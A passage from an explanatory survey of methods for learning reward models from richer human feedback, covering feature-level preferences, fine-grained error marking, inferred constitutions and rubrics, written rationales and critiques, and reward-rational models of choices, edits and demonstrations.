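Participants who compared all six features took significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, found it harder to describe their preferences and were more frustrated. Participants who compared the features and also described the important ones showed no significant increase on any of these measures. Peng and colleagues infer that describing what matters feels more natural than judging every feature. But the group that did both tasks had more to do, and each group had only 12 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

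The method also needs a known list of features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them. Peng and colleagues note that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size. Exchanging feature values is much harder in text than in a table. To exchange the toxicity of two answers, somebody would have to rewrite them, which could change other features too.

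### Marking errors in a text

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that needed no table of features. Annotators read a language model's answers to questions that came with source passages, and marked the spans of text that contained each kind of error. For each kind, the researchers trained a separate reward model to detect it.

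| Error category | Unit that the reward model scores | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 |

During reinforcement learning, the language model receives each reward at the end of the unit of text it applies to. In one example, the question is whether water boils more quickly at high altitude. The answer's first sentence, that water takes longer to boil there, is false and is given +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is true and is given +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer one score, which would not show where the mistake is.

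Wu and colleagues trained a T5 model this way and compared it with one trained by RLHF on overall preferences from the same annotators. People judged the new model's answers more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent, with ties in the rest. Its answers also contained fewer irrelevant passages and factual errors. The new model had a small lead in overall quality, winning 30.5 percent of comparisons and losing 24.5 percent, even though the other model was trained directly on judgments of overall quality.

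The new method both separates the kinds of error and locates them. A test on toxicity shows the effect of locating errors alone, since there was only one kind of error. Rewarding each sentence instead of the whole text reduced the average toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081.

Marking up one answer in detail took annotators about six minutes per question, as did making all six comparisons among four answers. Annotators agreed with each other more on the separate error categories than on overall preferences, although they often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. The reward model for completeness predicted held-out comparisons with 70.9 percent accuracy, compared with 57.2 percent for the overall preference model. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous.

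### When nobody lists the features

Someone still had to choose the three error categories, and most existing preference datasets contain no such labels. Sparse autoencoders can find features in the answers, as in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. Another approach is to have a language model guess why people made their choices.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) do this to keep a model from drifting towards a few dominant features when it trains repeatedly on its own answers. They call their method preference feature preservation (PFP).

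1. GPT-4o reads a pair and the recorded choice. In each of five areas (style, tone, harmlessness, the user's background knowledge and informativeness), it picks the likeliest reason from five options. For style, the options are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.
2. Small classifiers learn to predict these features from the prompt alone.
3. For new prompts, an algorithm adjusts the predictions so that each feature is about as common as in the original data.
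4. GPT-4o turns the features for each prompt into two differently worded instructions. The language model writes one answer under each, its DPO score decides which answer is the chosen one, and DPO trains it on the result.

The adjustment in the third step corrects a distortion introduced by the classifier. Depth accounted for 65 percent of the original labels for informativeness. The classifier raised that share to 82 percent, and the adjustment lowered it to 61 percent.

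After four rounds of training a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, PFP had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.24 percent on AlpacaEval 2. The same kind of training without features reached 14.23 percent, with answers twice as long. Over three random seeds, PFP averaged 14.61 percent and training without features averaged 13.15. Assigning features at random gave 11.58 percent, using the classifiers' predictions gave 12.52, and adjusting those predictions to preserve the overall mix of features gave 15.24. Preserving that mix therefore seems to have helped more than guessing the right feature for each prompt. The classifiers matched GPT-4o's labels only 50 to 69 percent of the time, and those labels were themselves guesses. GPT-4o also had to name a preferred tone even if tone had played no part in the choice.

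*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does not use a fixed list. Its method reverses Constitutional AI by starting with the judgments and looking for written principles that would reproduce them.

1. A language model reads each pair with its recorded choice and proposes short rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
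3. For every remaining rule and every pair, a language model decides which answer the rule favors, or that it does not apply.
4. The algorithm discards rules that seldom apply or don't help to predict the choices. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top few, usually five, as the "constitution".

Researchers test a constitution by having a language model use it to judge pairs and counting how often the model agrees with the recorded choices. On 30 artificial pairs that followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 86.7 percent of the choices with a constitution and 37.8 percent without one. Findeis and colleagues then used 65 pairs from a human-annotated dataset to write a constitution and another 65 to test it. GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less often with the constitution (68.5 percent) than without it (72.6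 percent), probably because it already shared most of their preferences. When the researchers reversed every label, the constitution raised agreement with the labels from 26.9 to 66.4 percent.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) introduce OnlineRubrics, a method that checks for missing rubric criteria at every step of a model's training. They start with a human-written rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt. The rubric for one question about detecting carbon dioxide, for example, gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers can both earn full marks even though one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility.

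1. The current model and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a prompt, which form eight pairs.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences between the answers in each pair that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. The language model removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1 mini checks each answer against the old and new criteria, and reinforcement learning uses the resulting score as the reward.

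A Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion parameters had a win rate on AlpacaEval of 46.4 percent with the human-written rubrics alone and 55.0 percent with the new criteria. After adjustment for length, the win rate rose less, from 28.0 to 30.4 percent. Criteria that o3-mini generated from single answers gave an unadjusted win rate of only 48.1 percent, so comparing answers helped it find useful criteria. But no person chose between the answers in these pairs, so the new criteria reflect o3-mini's standards for a good answer and add no information about human preferences.

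### Do guessed features restate the ambiguity?

If the correct answer is always the longer one, Inverse Constitutional AI would rank "select the correct answer" and "select the longer answer" equally, and which one made the final list could depend on chance. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that very different constitutions can explain the same data, and that a rule can predict annotators' choices without being their reason for making them.

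Finding a harmful rule in preference data can be useful because a reward model may learn that rule anyway. In 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a rule that favored overly long answers applied to 97.1 percent of pairs and matched the recorded preference in 57.1 percent of those. A developer could respond by removing or rebalancing pairs. But the data may also reflect harmful rules that are missing from the constitution, the list of rules inferred from the pairs.

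Findeis and colleagues also present evidence that their constitutions reflect real patterns in the preference data. Many of the rules found in the artificial data closely matched the true ones, and constitutions worked on pairs that had not been used to write them. A constitution that GPT-4o wrote for the reversed labels also worked for other models, raising Claude 3 Opus's agreement with those labels from 24.2 to 58.9 percent.

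None of these tests settles the objection. The artificial pairs came from three separate rules with ten pairs each, so they did not contain the overlap between features that causes the problem. The held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the rest, so they would share its accidental correlations. The reversed labels are a weak test because flipping GPT-4o's ordinary judgments gave 72.3 percent agreement, more than the constitution did. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary rules may be enough to make a model reverse all its judgments.

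A language model brings some outside knowledge to the guess. It may rate correctness as a more plausible reason than length, and it will often be right. But this knowledge comes from its training, not from the annotators, so it is least reliable where their reasons are unusual. Developers could find pairs on which the competing rules disagree and have people judge those. They could also ask annotators directly, as Peng and colleagues did.

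### Putting the scores back together

Training usually needs a single reward, so developers have to combine the judgments of separate features. The methods do this differently.

| Method | How it combines features | What sets their importance |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Weighted sum | Weights learned from overall choices |
| Wu and colleagues | Weighted sum over error categories and parts of the text | Weights chosen by the developers |
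| PFP | Instructions that include one feature from each area | How common each feature was in the original data |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | A language model applies a short list of rules | The language model's judgment when rules conflict |
| OnlineRubrics | Weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights | Weights from the rubric's human author and o3-mini |

Suppose OnlineRubrics gives the limewater rubric a new criterion, worth 3 points, for leaving out irrelevant details. The answer with the remark about solubility then scores 9/12, or 0.75, and the one without it scores 1. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the direction of training has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric and their weights are correct, so adding a mistaken criterion could increase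 the error.

A weighted sum also makes features trade off at a fixed rate. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used, replacing a true sentence with a false one lowers the total by 1.0 point, and each additional relevant part of a sentence adds 0.3, so four more relevant parts outweigh the false claim. The weights are hard to interpret on their own, because a feature's influence also depends on the scale of its scores. Relevance and completeness both have a weight of 0.3, but relevance scores are always +1 or −1 while completeness scores have no fixed range, so the two need not be equally important. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a rubric that rewards both brevity and the absence of padding counts much the same thing twice.

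Small changes in the reward weights can have large effects. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter. The share of sentences that their reward model classified as factually sound fell from 86 to 76 percent, and completeness fell too. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the source passages. It answered directly but often made things up when the factuality reward was removed instead.

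No fixed set of weights can express a preference for extra detail only when the answer is correct. A reward model could represent this preference with another feature that is present only when an answer is both correct and detailed, but somebody would have to think of that feature. Peng and colleagues' method can at least learn its weights from people's overall choices. Those choices help determine the weights only if the features vary independently enough across the pairs, or if people also say which features they ignored.

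## What is gained when people explain their choice in words?

Annotators can also give their reasons in their own words, without a list of features. When an annotator chooses between two attempts at the video game CoinRun, the choice alone doesn't show whether they liked that the agent reached the coin or that it ran to the right. They can make this clear by writing "I chose this one because it got the coin." A rationale is a statement of why someone preferred one answer to another, and a critique is a comment on what is good or bad in a single answer.

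A one-sentence explanation can help distinguish the three weightings of correctness and length, even if the correct answer is always the longer one. Suppose that an annotator who values only correctness always gives it as the reason, one who values only length always gives length, and one who values both gives each half the time. The rationale "because it is correct" then raises the probability of the correctness-only weighting from 0.33 to 0.67 and rules out the length-only weighting. Ten such rationales raise the correctness-only probability to 0.999, provided that annotators know their own reasons.

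### Revising answers from written feedback

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), from 2023, was an early attempt to train language models on such comments. A model answers a prompt, and a person writes free-form comments on the answer. Training then has three steps.

1. A language model uses the comment to write several revised answers.
2. Another model picks the revision that best follows the comment. For code, automatic tests can do this instead.
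3. The original model learns to imitate the selected revision, given only the prompt.

The researchers tested ILF on summaries and computer programs. Only the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could learn from comments on summaries. Imitating the revised summaries worked better than imitating human-written ones. One round of ILF did worse than generating 64 summaries and keeping the one scored highest by a reward model trained on comparisons. Using that reward model to pick from 64 summaries by the ILF-trained model worked best, so the models had apparently learned different things from the comments and the comparisons.

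ILF needs a new comment for every answer it improves, whereas a trained reward model can score any number of answers. ILF also doesn't use the comment in its last step, where the model learns to imitate everything in the revised answer, including features the comment didn't mention.

### Adding the rationale to the DPO loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, keep the words in the training objective. They treat the choice and the rationale as two parts of one observation, whose probability is

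P(choice and rationale) = P(choice) × P(rationale, given the choice)

DPO already provides the first factor. For the second, the language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the choice, and calculates how probable the rationale is as an explanation. Taking logarithms and adding a weight γ gives

Rationale-DPO loss = DPO loss − γ log π(rationale | prompt, answers, choice)

The extra term trains the model to write the explanation.

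Just and colleagues had language models with up to eight billion parameters, rather than annotators, write these rationales for choices already recorded in two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, Mistral 7B wrote the rationales and was then trained on them, and GPT-4o judged the responses. On Orca, DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60 percent of comparisons against the model before preference training, while Rationale-DPO needed about 3,000 and eventually passed 66 percent. The Rationale-DPO model also beat the DPO model in more than 60 percent of direct comparisons on both datasets.

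Training with rationales also made the model's answers shorter. After training on Orca, the Rationale-DPO model's answers were less than a fifth as long as the DPO model's, and it did slightly better on trivia questions (35.7 percent correct against 34.9). Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. But Mistral generated those rationales, so conciseness may not be the real reason the answers were preferred.

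Two tests show that the content of the rationales affects the trained model. When the researchers shuffled the rationales so that each was attached to the wrong pair, the model trained on them won less than 1 percent of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. When they reversed the rationales' meaning instead, the new model won 10 percent of comparisons with the original and lost 87 percent. The shuffled version may have failed partly because it trained the model to write text unrelated to the prompt, which could damage any model.

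The loss does not require the choice to depend on the rationale. In the rice example, the rationale might cite answer A's storage advice, but the DPO part of the loss would still reward brevity as well. The rationale can influence the model's answers only because the same weights produce both.

### Making the reason account for the choice

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, present ReCouPLe, a method for training reward models for robots. In their example, a robot should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the movement that picks up the red one. A reward model that relies only on color fits these choices perfectly, but it would later score picking up a small red box above picking up a large blue one.

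ReCouPLe represents a movement as a list of numbers φ, which a trainable encoder produces. A fixed language model turns the task description into a list θ and the rationale, such as "the cube is larger", into a list ψ. The movement's score is r = φ · θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the rationale and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

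φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The score splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. The main loss is the Bradley–Terry loss calculated from r∥ alone, so the part of the score that matches the rationale has to predict the choice. A second term, which has two versions, limits what r⊥ can contribute.

- **The equality version (ReCouPLe-EC)** penalizes the squared difference between the two movements' values of r⊥. The remainder should be the same for both.
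- **The inequality version (ReCouPLe-IC)** only pushes the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥. It also includes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the whole score.

A third term keeps r∥ from taking over the entire score, so that the remainder can still hold other information about the task.

As an example of the equality version, let ψ be (1, 0) and θ be (1, 1), with an encoder that puts size in the first number and color in the second. The large red box is (1, 1) and the small blue box is (0, 0), so they score 2 and 0. With the colors swapped, the large blue box is (1, 0) and the small red box is (0, 1), so they tie at 1. The equality term penalizes the original pair because the second numbers differ. If training removes that difference and doubles the first number, the large box scores 2 and the small one 0 in either color.

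The example assumes that the encoder already represents size in the direction of the rationale. At the start of training, nothing connects the words "the cube is larger" with size in the encoder's output. If the larger cube were red in every task, the encoder could represent color in that direction instead and still satisfy every part of the loss. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when it had to place it, while the rationale stayed the same, so no single color matched "larger" in every task. A language model that scores text may need less of this help, since it has already learned how words such as "correct" relate to what they describe.

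The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct movement higher after the researchers swapped the colors. Each model trained on two tasks, with either camera images or numerical data about the objects as input.

| Method | Pick up (data) | Place (data) | Pick up (images) | Push (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Rationale as an extra training target | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
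| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |

Before the swap, every method was right at least about 85 percent of the time. After it, the model trained only on comparisons scored 16.7 percent, well below chance, because it mostly followed the color. The second row is a free-text adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method from the mushroom experiments. Like Rationale-DPO, it adds the rationale to the loss without requiring the rationale to account for the choice, and it helped much less than ReCouPLe-EC. If the same holds for language models, Rationale-DPO may offer little protection against learning the wrong feature when two features always occur together.

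More varied training tasks reduced the benefit of rationales when the data was numerical. With four training tasks, comparisons alone averaged 86 percent after the swap on numerical data, and ReCouPLe-EC averaged 88 percent. On images, the averages were 71 and 99 percent.

The equality version works best when one reason explains every choice and the movements otherwise differ little, as in this experiment. In another experiment, the background color was the misleading feature, and each rationale named one of several reasons, such as keeping a firm grip. The inequality version did better there, scoring 79 and 90 percent on two tasks, compared with 71 and 76 percent for the equality version and 37 and 23 percent for comparisons alone.

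Annotators might not have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the pairs had a rationale, ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78 percent on the pick-up task, compared with 82 percent when all of them did. With twice as many pairs, it reached 91 percent, while the other methods barely improved. But these tests all used simulated robots and program-generated rationales, so the stated reason was always accurate. Hwang and colleagues note that rationales from people may be noisy and costly to collect.

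### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write their own critique comparing two answers and then name the better one. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever their verdict matches the recorded choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a model guessing between two verdicts is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came before the guess. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right one.

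In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model labels both factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The human annotator also picks the first, but because the second inaccurately blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. Rewarding the model for this correct choice teaches it to favor structure and overlook errors.

Wang and colleagues measured how common this is using HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that includes critiques written by people. A flawed critique accompanied 26 percent of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 percent of those from a specialized reward model with seven billion parameters. A critique counted as flawed if it did not match the human one closely enough, so the figures may include some valid reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

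Their remedy rewards the reasons as well as the verdict. A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the reward model's critique, leaving out minor complaints. It then calculates an F1 score, which is high only if the reward model makes most of the human's points and few others. If the human makes two points and the reward model makes three, including both of the human's, the F1 score is 0.8. If they share only one point, it is 0.4. The reward is

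- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a correct verdict with an F1 score of 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ for a correct verdict with a higher F1 score

where λ is between 0 and 1. On 49 critiques that the researchers labeled by hand, this comparison identified good and bad critiques with 86 percent accuracy. Asking the same language model to judge the critiques directly, without the human version, gave 49 percent.

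Human critiques are expensive, and most of the 164,000 training pairs had none. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second model, MetaRM, on the pairs with human critiques to predict the reward, and use its predictions for the rest. MetaRM has to keep learning because the reward model's critiques change during training. Giving the extra reward only where a human critique existed worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

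For a seven-billion-parameter reward model, the extra reward improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks and raised the average from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8, which does not match its individual scores.) The gain is modest, and several conventional reward models of similar size scored between 66 and 69 percent without writing critiques. The choice of reward model mattered more in reinforcement learning. On average, four AI judges preferred answers from a language model trained with the new reward model 52 percent of the time, and answers from one trained with the verdict-only version 39 percent of the time. The preferred answers were also shorter, so a bias toward longer answers does not explain the result.

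A matching critique shows that the reward model can generate the human's reason, but not that its verdict depends on that reason. A stronger test would be to change only the feature the critique mentions and check whether the verdict changes.

### Training the language model on critiques

Several methods from 2026 return to the idea behind ILF and train the language model itself on critiques. A model often answers better when its prompt includes a critique of its last attempt, and these methods train it to answer that well without the critique. Researchers call this self-distillation, because the teacher is the same model with more information.

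Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model answer a prompt several times. A much larger language model criticizes each answer, and the learner revises it. Training then changes the probability of writing the revised answer from the original prompt alone, in proportion to

score of the revised answer − average score of the first answers

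Suppose one of four first answers is correct and all four revisions are. Each revision then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the model learns from all of them. A common alternative compares the revisions with each other, but since they all score 1, every weight would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from its successful corrections. Song and colleagues also tested feedback modeling, which adds a loss for predicting the critique and can extract information even from failed attempts.

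Critiques can also come from ordinary conversations. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the messages that people send after reading an answer. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds a sentence, and the user complains. The method goes back to the original answer and calculates, for each token,

log( probability given the prompt and the user's next message / probability given the prompt alone )

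If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.05, the log ratio is −2.3 and training makes that token less likely. If a token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.90, the log ratio is +0.6. The method can therefore discourage the extra sentence without discouraging the "yes". When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

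### Gains on tasks with checkable answers

The largest gains are on problems with a known solution. Song and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying. Reinforcement learning on scores alone raised accuracy from 6 to 37 percent, while self-distillation reached 80 percent and feedback modeling reached 88. The differences were much smaller on a set of mathematics problems, where the three methods scored 53, 55 and 57 percent.

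Some of the benefit comes from having a second try, even without an explanation. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques with different amounts of detail. When every first attempt at a problem failed, the model received a critique and tried again, and reinforcement learning used both rounds of attempts. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions.

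| Feedback during training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| A statement that the answer is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| The same statement and the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| A step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

More than 40 percent of the total gain came without any explanation of the mistake. The gain also depended on the training method. For the Qwen 2.5 model, training on critique-guided revisions added only 0.6 points at first. Choosing better revisions added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to tokens to which the model had assigned low probability added 3.1.

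In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that critiques work best when they follow the model's own reasoning. Self-distillation with step-by-step critiques scored 16.1 points higher than reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, and 5.3 points higher than self-distillation with a reference solution. This is probably because a step-by-step critique changes the model's probabilities only where its reasoning went wrong, while a reference solution may take a different route from the start.

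These results don't show that critiques clarify what people want, because a checker already determines which answers to a puzzle are good, and the critique helps the model find them. With preferences, the difficulty is knowing which answers are good.

### Gains on preferences

There is less evidence on preferences. Song and colleagues also trained their model to write stories, which a language model scored from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning on scores alone gave an average of 6.8, feedback modeling 8.4 and self-distillation 8.8. On a broader writing test with a different task mix, the best version of reinforcement learning without the new methods scored 6.3 and self-distillation 6.7. Language models wrote the critiques and judged the results, so these gains show that the model came closer to AI judges' standards.

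Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations between real users and older chatbots, selected because the users' messages contained feedback. The table gives scores in percent before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the scores in the other columns depend on AI judges.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
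|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

The gains are small, apart from one of 8.2 points. They seem to come from the users' messages, since training Qwen3 4B to imitate the chatbots' answers in the same conversations cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. When the conversations were picked at random, the larger Qwen model gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6 and lost 0.6 on mathematics and coding. The study doesn't compare the method with DPO on pairs built from the same conversations, so it doesn't show whether users' words teach more than their choices would have.

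The method adapted faster to individual tastes. Another language model played a user who wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in more than 85 percent of comparisons, and after 200 exchanges, in more than 95 percent. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste, the trained model's summaries changed to match. However, the same language model played the user and judged the summaries, and real users are unlikely to be so consistent.

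Follow-up messages can also be ambiguous. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, the message doesn't show whether the user wants formality in this email, in all work emails or in every answer. The model must infer how broadly the request applies, and training then builds that inference into its weights. Users may also push for unsafe or misleading answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish such pressure from legitimate feedback, and suggest adding written principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret each message.

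## How can choices, words, edits and demonstrations be combined?

An annotator can choose between two answers, explain the choice and then edit the better answer. To learn from all three, an algorithm needs a common way to infer the annotator's preferences from each one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one for robots in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assume that people are more likely to pick options with a higher reward.

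### Feedback as a choice

If C is the set of options, the probability that a person gives the feedback c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

where r is the reward. The β here measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and it plays a different role from the β in DPO. When it is 0, the person picks at random. As it grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

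To apply the formula, developers have to specify the options and what each one stands for. The table adapts these to language models where possible.

| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers shown | The chosen answer |
| Demonstration | Every answer the person could have written | The answer the person wrote |
| Edit | The original answer and the edited one | The edited answer |
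| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person could have given | Any behavior that fits the instruction |
| Switching off a robot | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping at that point instead of carrying on |

In a comparison, the person sees all the options, but for a demonstration, the algorithm has to assume what the options were. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person preferred it to every alternative instead of just one, but only if the person could have produced those alternatives. The table treats an edit as a comparison with the original answer, but an algorithm could also count every other possible edit as an option. Jeon and colleagues do this when someone corrects a robot by pushing its arm.

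The last column matters most for words, because a sentence has no reward of its own. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by including the instruction to stay still among the options. Peng and colleagues reasoned similarly when they inferred that features people left out of their descriptions did not matter.

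### A worked update

As in the earlier examples, the algorithm takes each piece of feedback in turn, multiplies the probability of each possible reward by the probability of that feedback under that reward, and rescales the results.

In the correctness-and-length example, suppose the annotator chooses the long correct answer, writes "because it is correct", then cuts 100 words from it while keeping it correct. The table shows how this feedback updates the three weightings, using illustrative numbers.

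| | Correctness only | Length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the choice | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| *After the choice* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Assumed probability of the rationale | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *After the rationale* | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the edit | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| *After the edit* | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

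As before, the choice alone changes nothing. The probabilities for the rationale allow for annotators sometimes misstating their reasons. They also fit the formula with a β of about 1.1, if annotators can name only correctness or length and each reason is treated as an answer that has only that feature.

For the edit, the annotator chooses between the original answer and the shorter one, with β = 1. Both versions are correct, so cutting 100 words changes the score by −w₂, and the probability of the edit is σ(−w₂). An annotator who cares only about correctness would make the cut half the time, while one who values length would rarely make it.

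None of the three weightings gives the edit a probability above 0.50, which suggests that the set is missing a weighting. An annotator who dislikes length, with weights of 3 on correctness and −1 on length, would make the original choice with the same probability of 0.88 and the edit with a probability of 0.73. The update can't assign any probability to this fourth weighting, because it only redistributes probability among the original three.

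Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, for a given reward, the pieces of feedback are independent. If the annotator mistook a wrong answer for a correct one, the choice and the rationale would both reflect that mistake, and the algorithm would count it twice. Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback a person decides to give is also a clue, which simple multiplication ignores. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks stopping is better than anything a correction could achieve.

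### When people are less reliable than assumed

The result of an update depends heavily on β. If β for the edit were 5 instead of 1, the probability of the correctness-only weighting would rise from 0.60 to 0.99. If β were 0.2, it would rise only to 0.63.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator mistakenly picks an answer whose true score is one point lower than the other's. With a β of 0.2, this mistake has a probability of 0.45 under the true reward, so the true reward remains plausible. With a β of 5, the probability is 0.007, and a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the annotator makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the choices at any β, and a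 low β then only slows learning.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in small grid worlds. To estimate β, they had each simulated person give 20 pieces of feedback based on rewards already given to the algorithm. The algorithm then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. The estimated β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the usual default of 1 when the simulated people made many mistakes. The researchers report that estimating β also helped in a study with real people, whose mistakes need not follow the formula. Developers could similarly calibrate annotators by asking them to apply a known rule and counting their errors.

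The most useful kind of feedback also depends on β. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm request either a demonstration or a comparison at each step. Demonstrations were more useful when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining it later. Developers of language models usually follow the same order, with supervised fine-tuning before preference pairs. However, the simulated people never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when β is low, even if people are equally reliable at both. Starting with demonstrations may therefore be a poor strategy when people can't demonstrate a task well.

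### When the options are not what the algorithm assumes

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only pack they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack would conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

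The worked example has the same weakness. Suppose the annotator had to cut the answer to fit a word limit. The edit is then no evidence about whether the annotator values length, and the probability of the correctness-only weighting should stay at 0.60 instead of rising to 0.75. If the annotator could have left the answer unchanged or added 100 words, cutting it is stronger evidence that the annotator doesn't value length, and the probability should rise to 0.87.

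Some mistakes about the options a person had cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues considered cases in which the person would give the same feedback whether they had the true options or the assumed ones. They prove that the expected loss is zero if the algorithm is as likely to assume too many options as too few.

The worst errors occurred when the robot treated an excellent option as rejected, even though it was never available to the person. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and the best of those crossed lava. A better route avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot treated that route as one the person had rejected, so it learned a badly wrong reward. In extreme cases, a robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

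People who edit text may overlook improvements in the same way. If a user softens the tone of an email but misses a wrong date, an algorithm that counts every possible edit as an option would treat the unchanged date as evidence that the user wanted it. Comparing only the edited email with the original avoids this error, because both contain the wrong date. This comparison gives less information about the user's preferences, but it requires less knowledge of what the user noticed.

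### Combining several kinds of feedback for simulated agents

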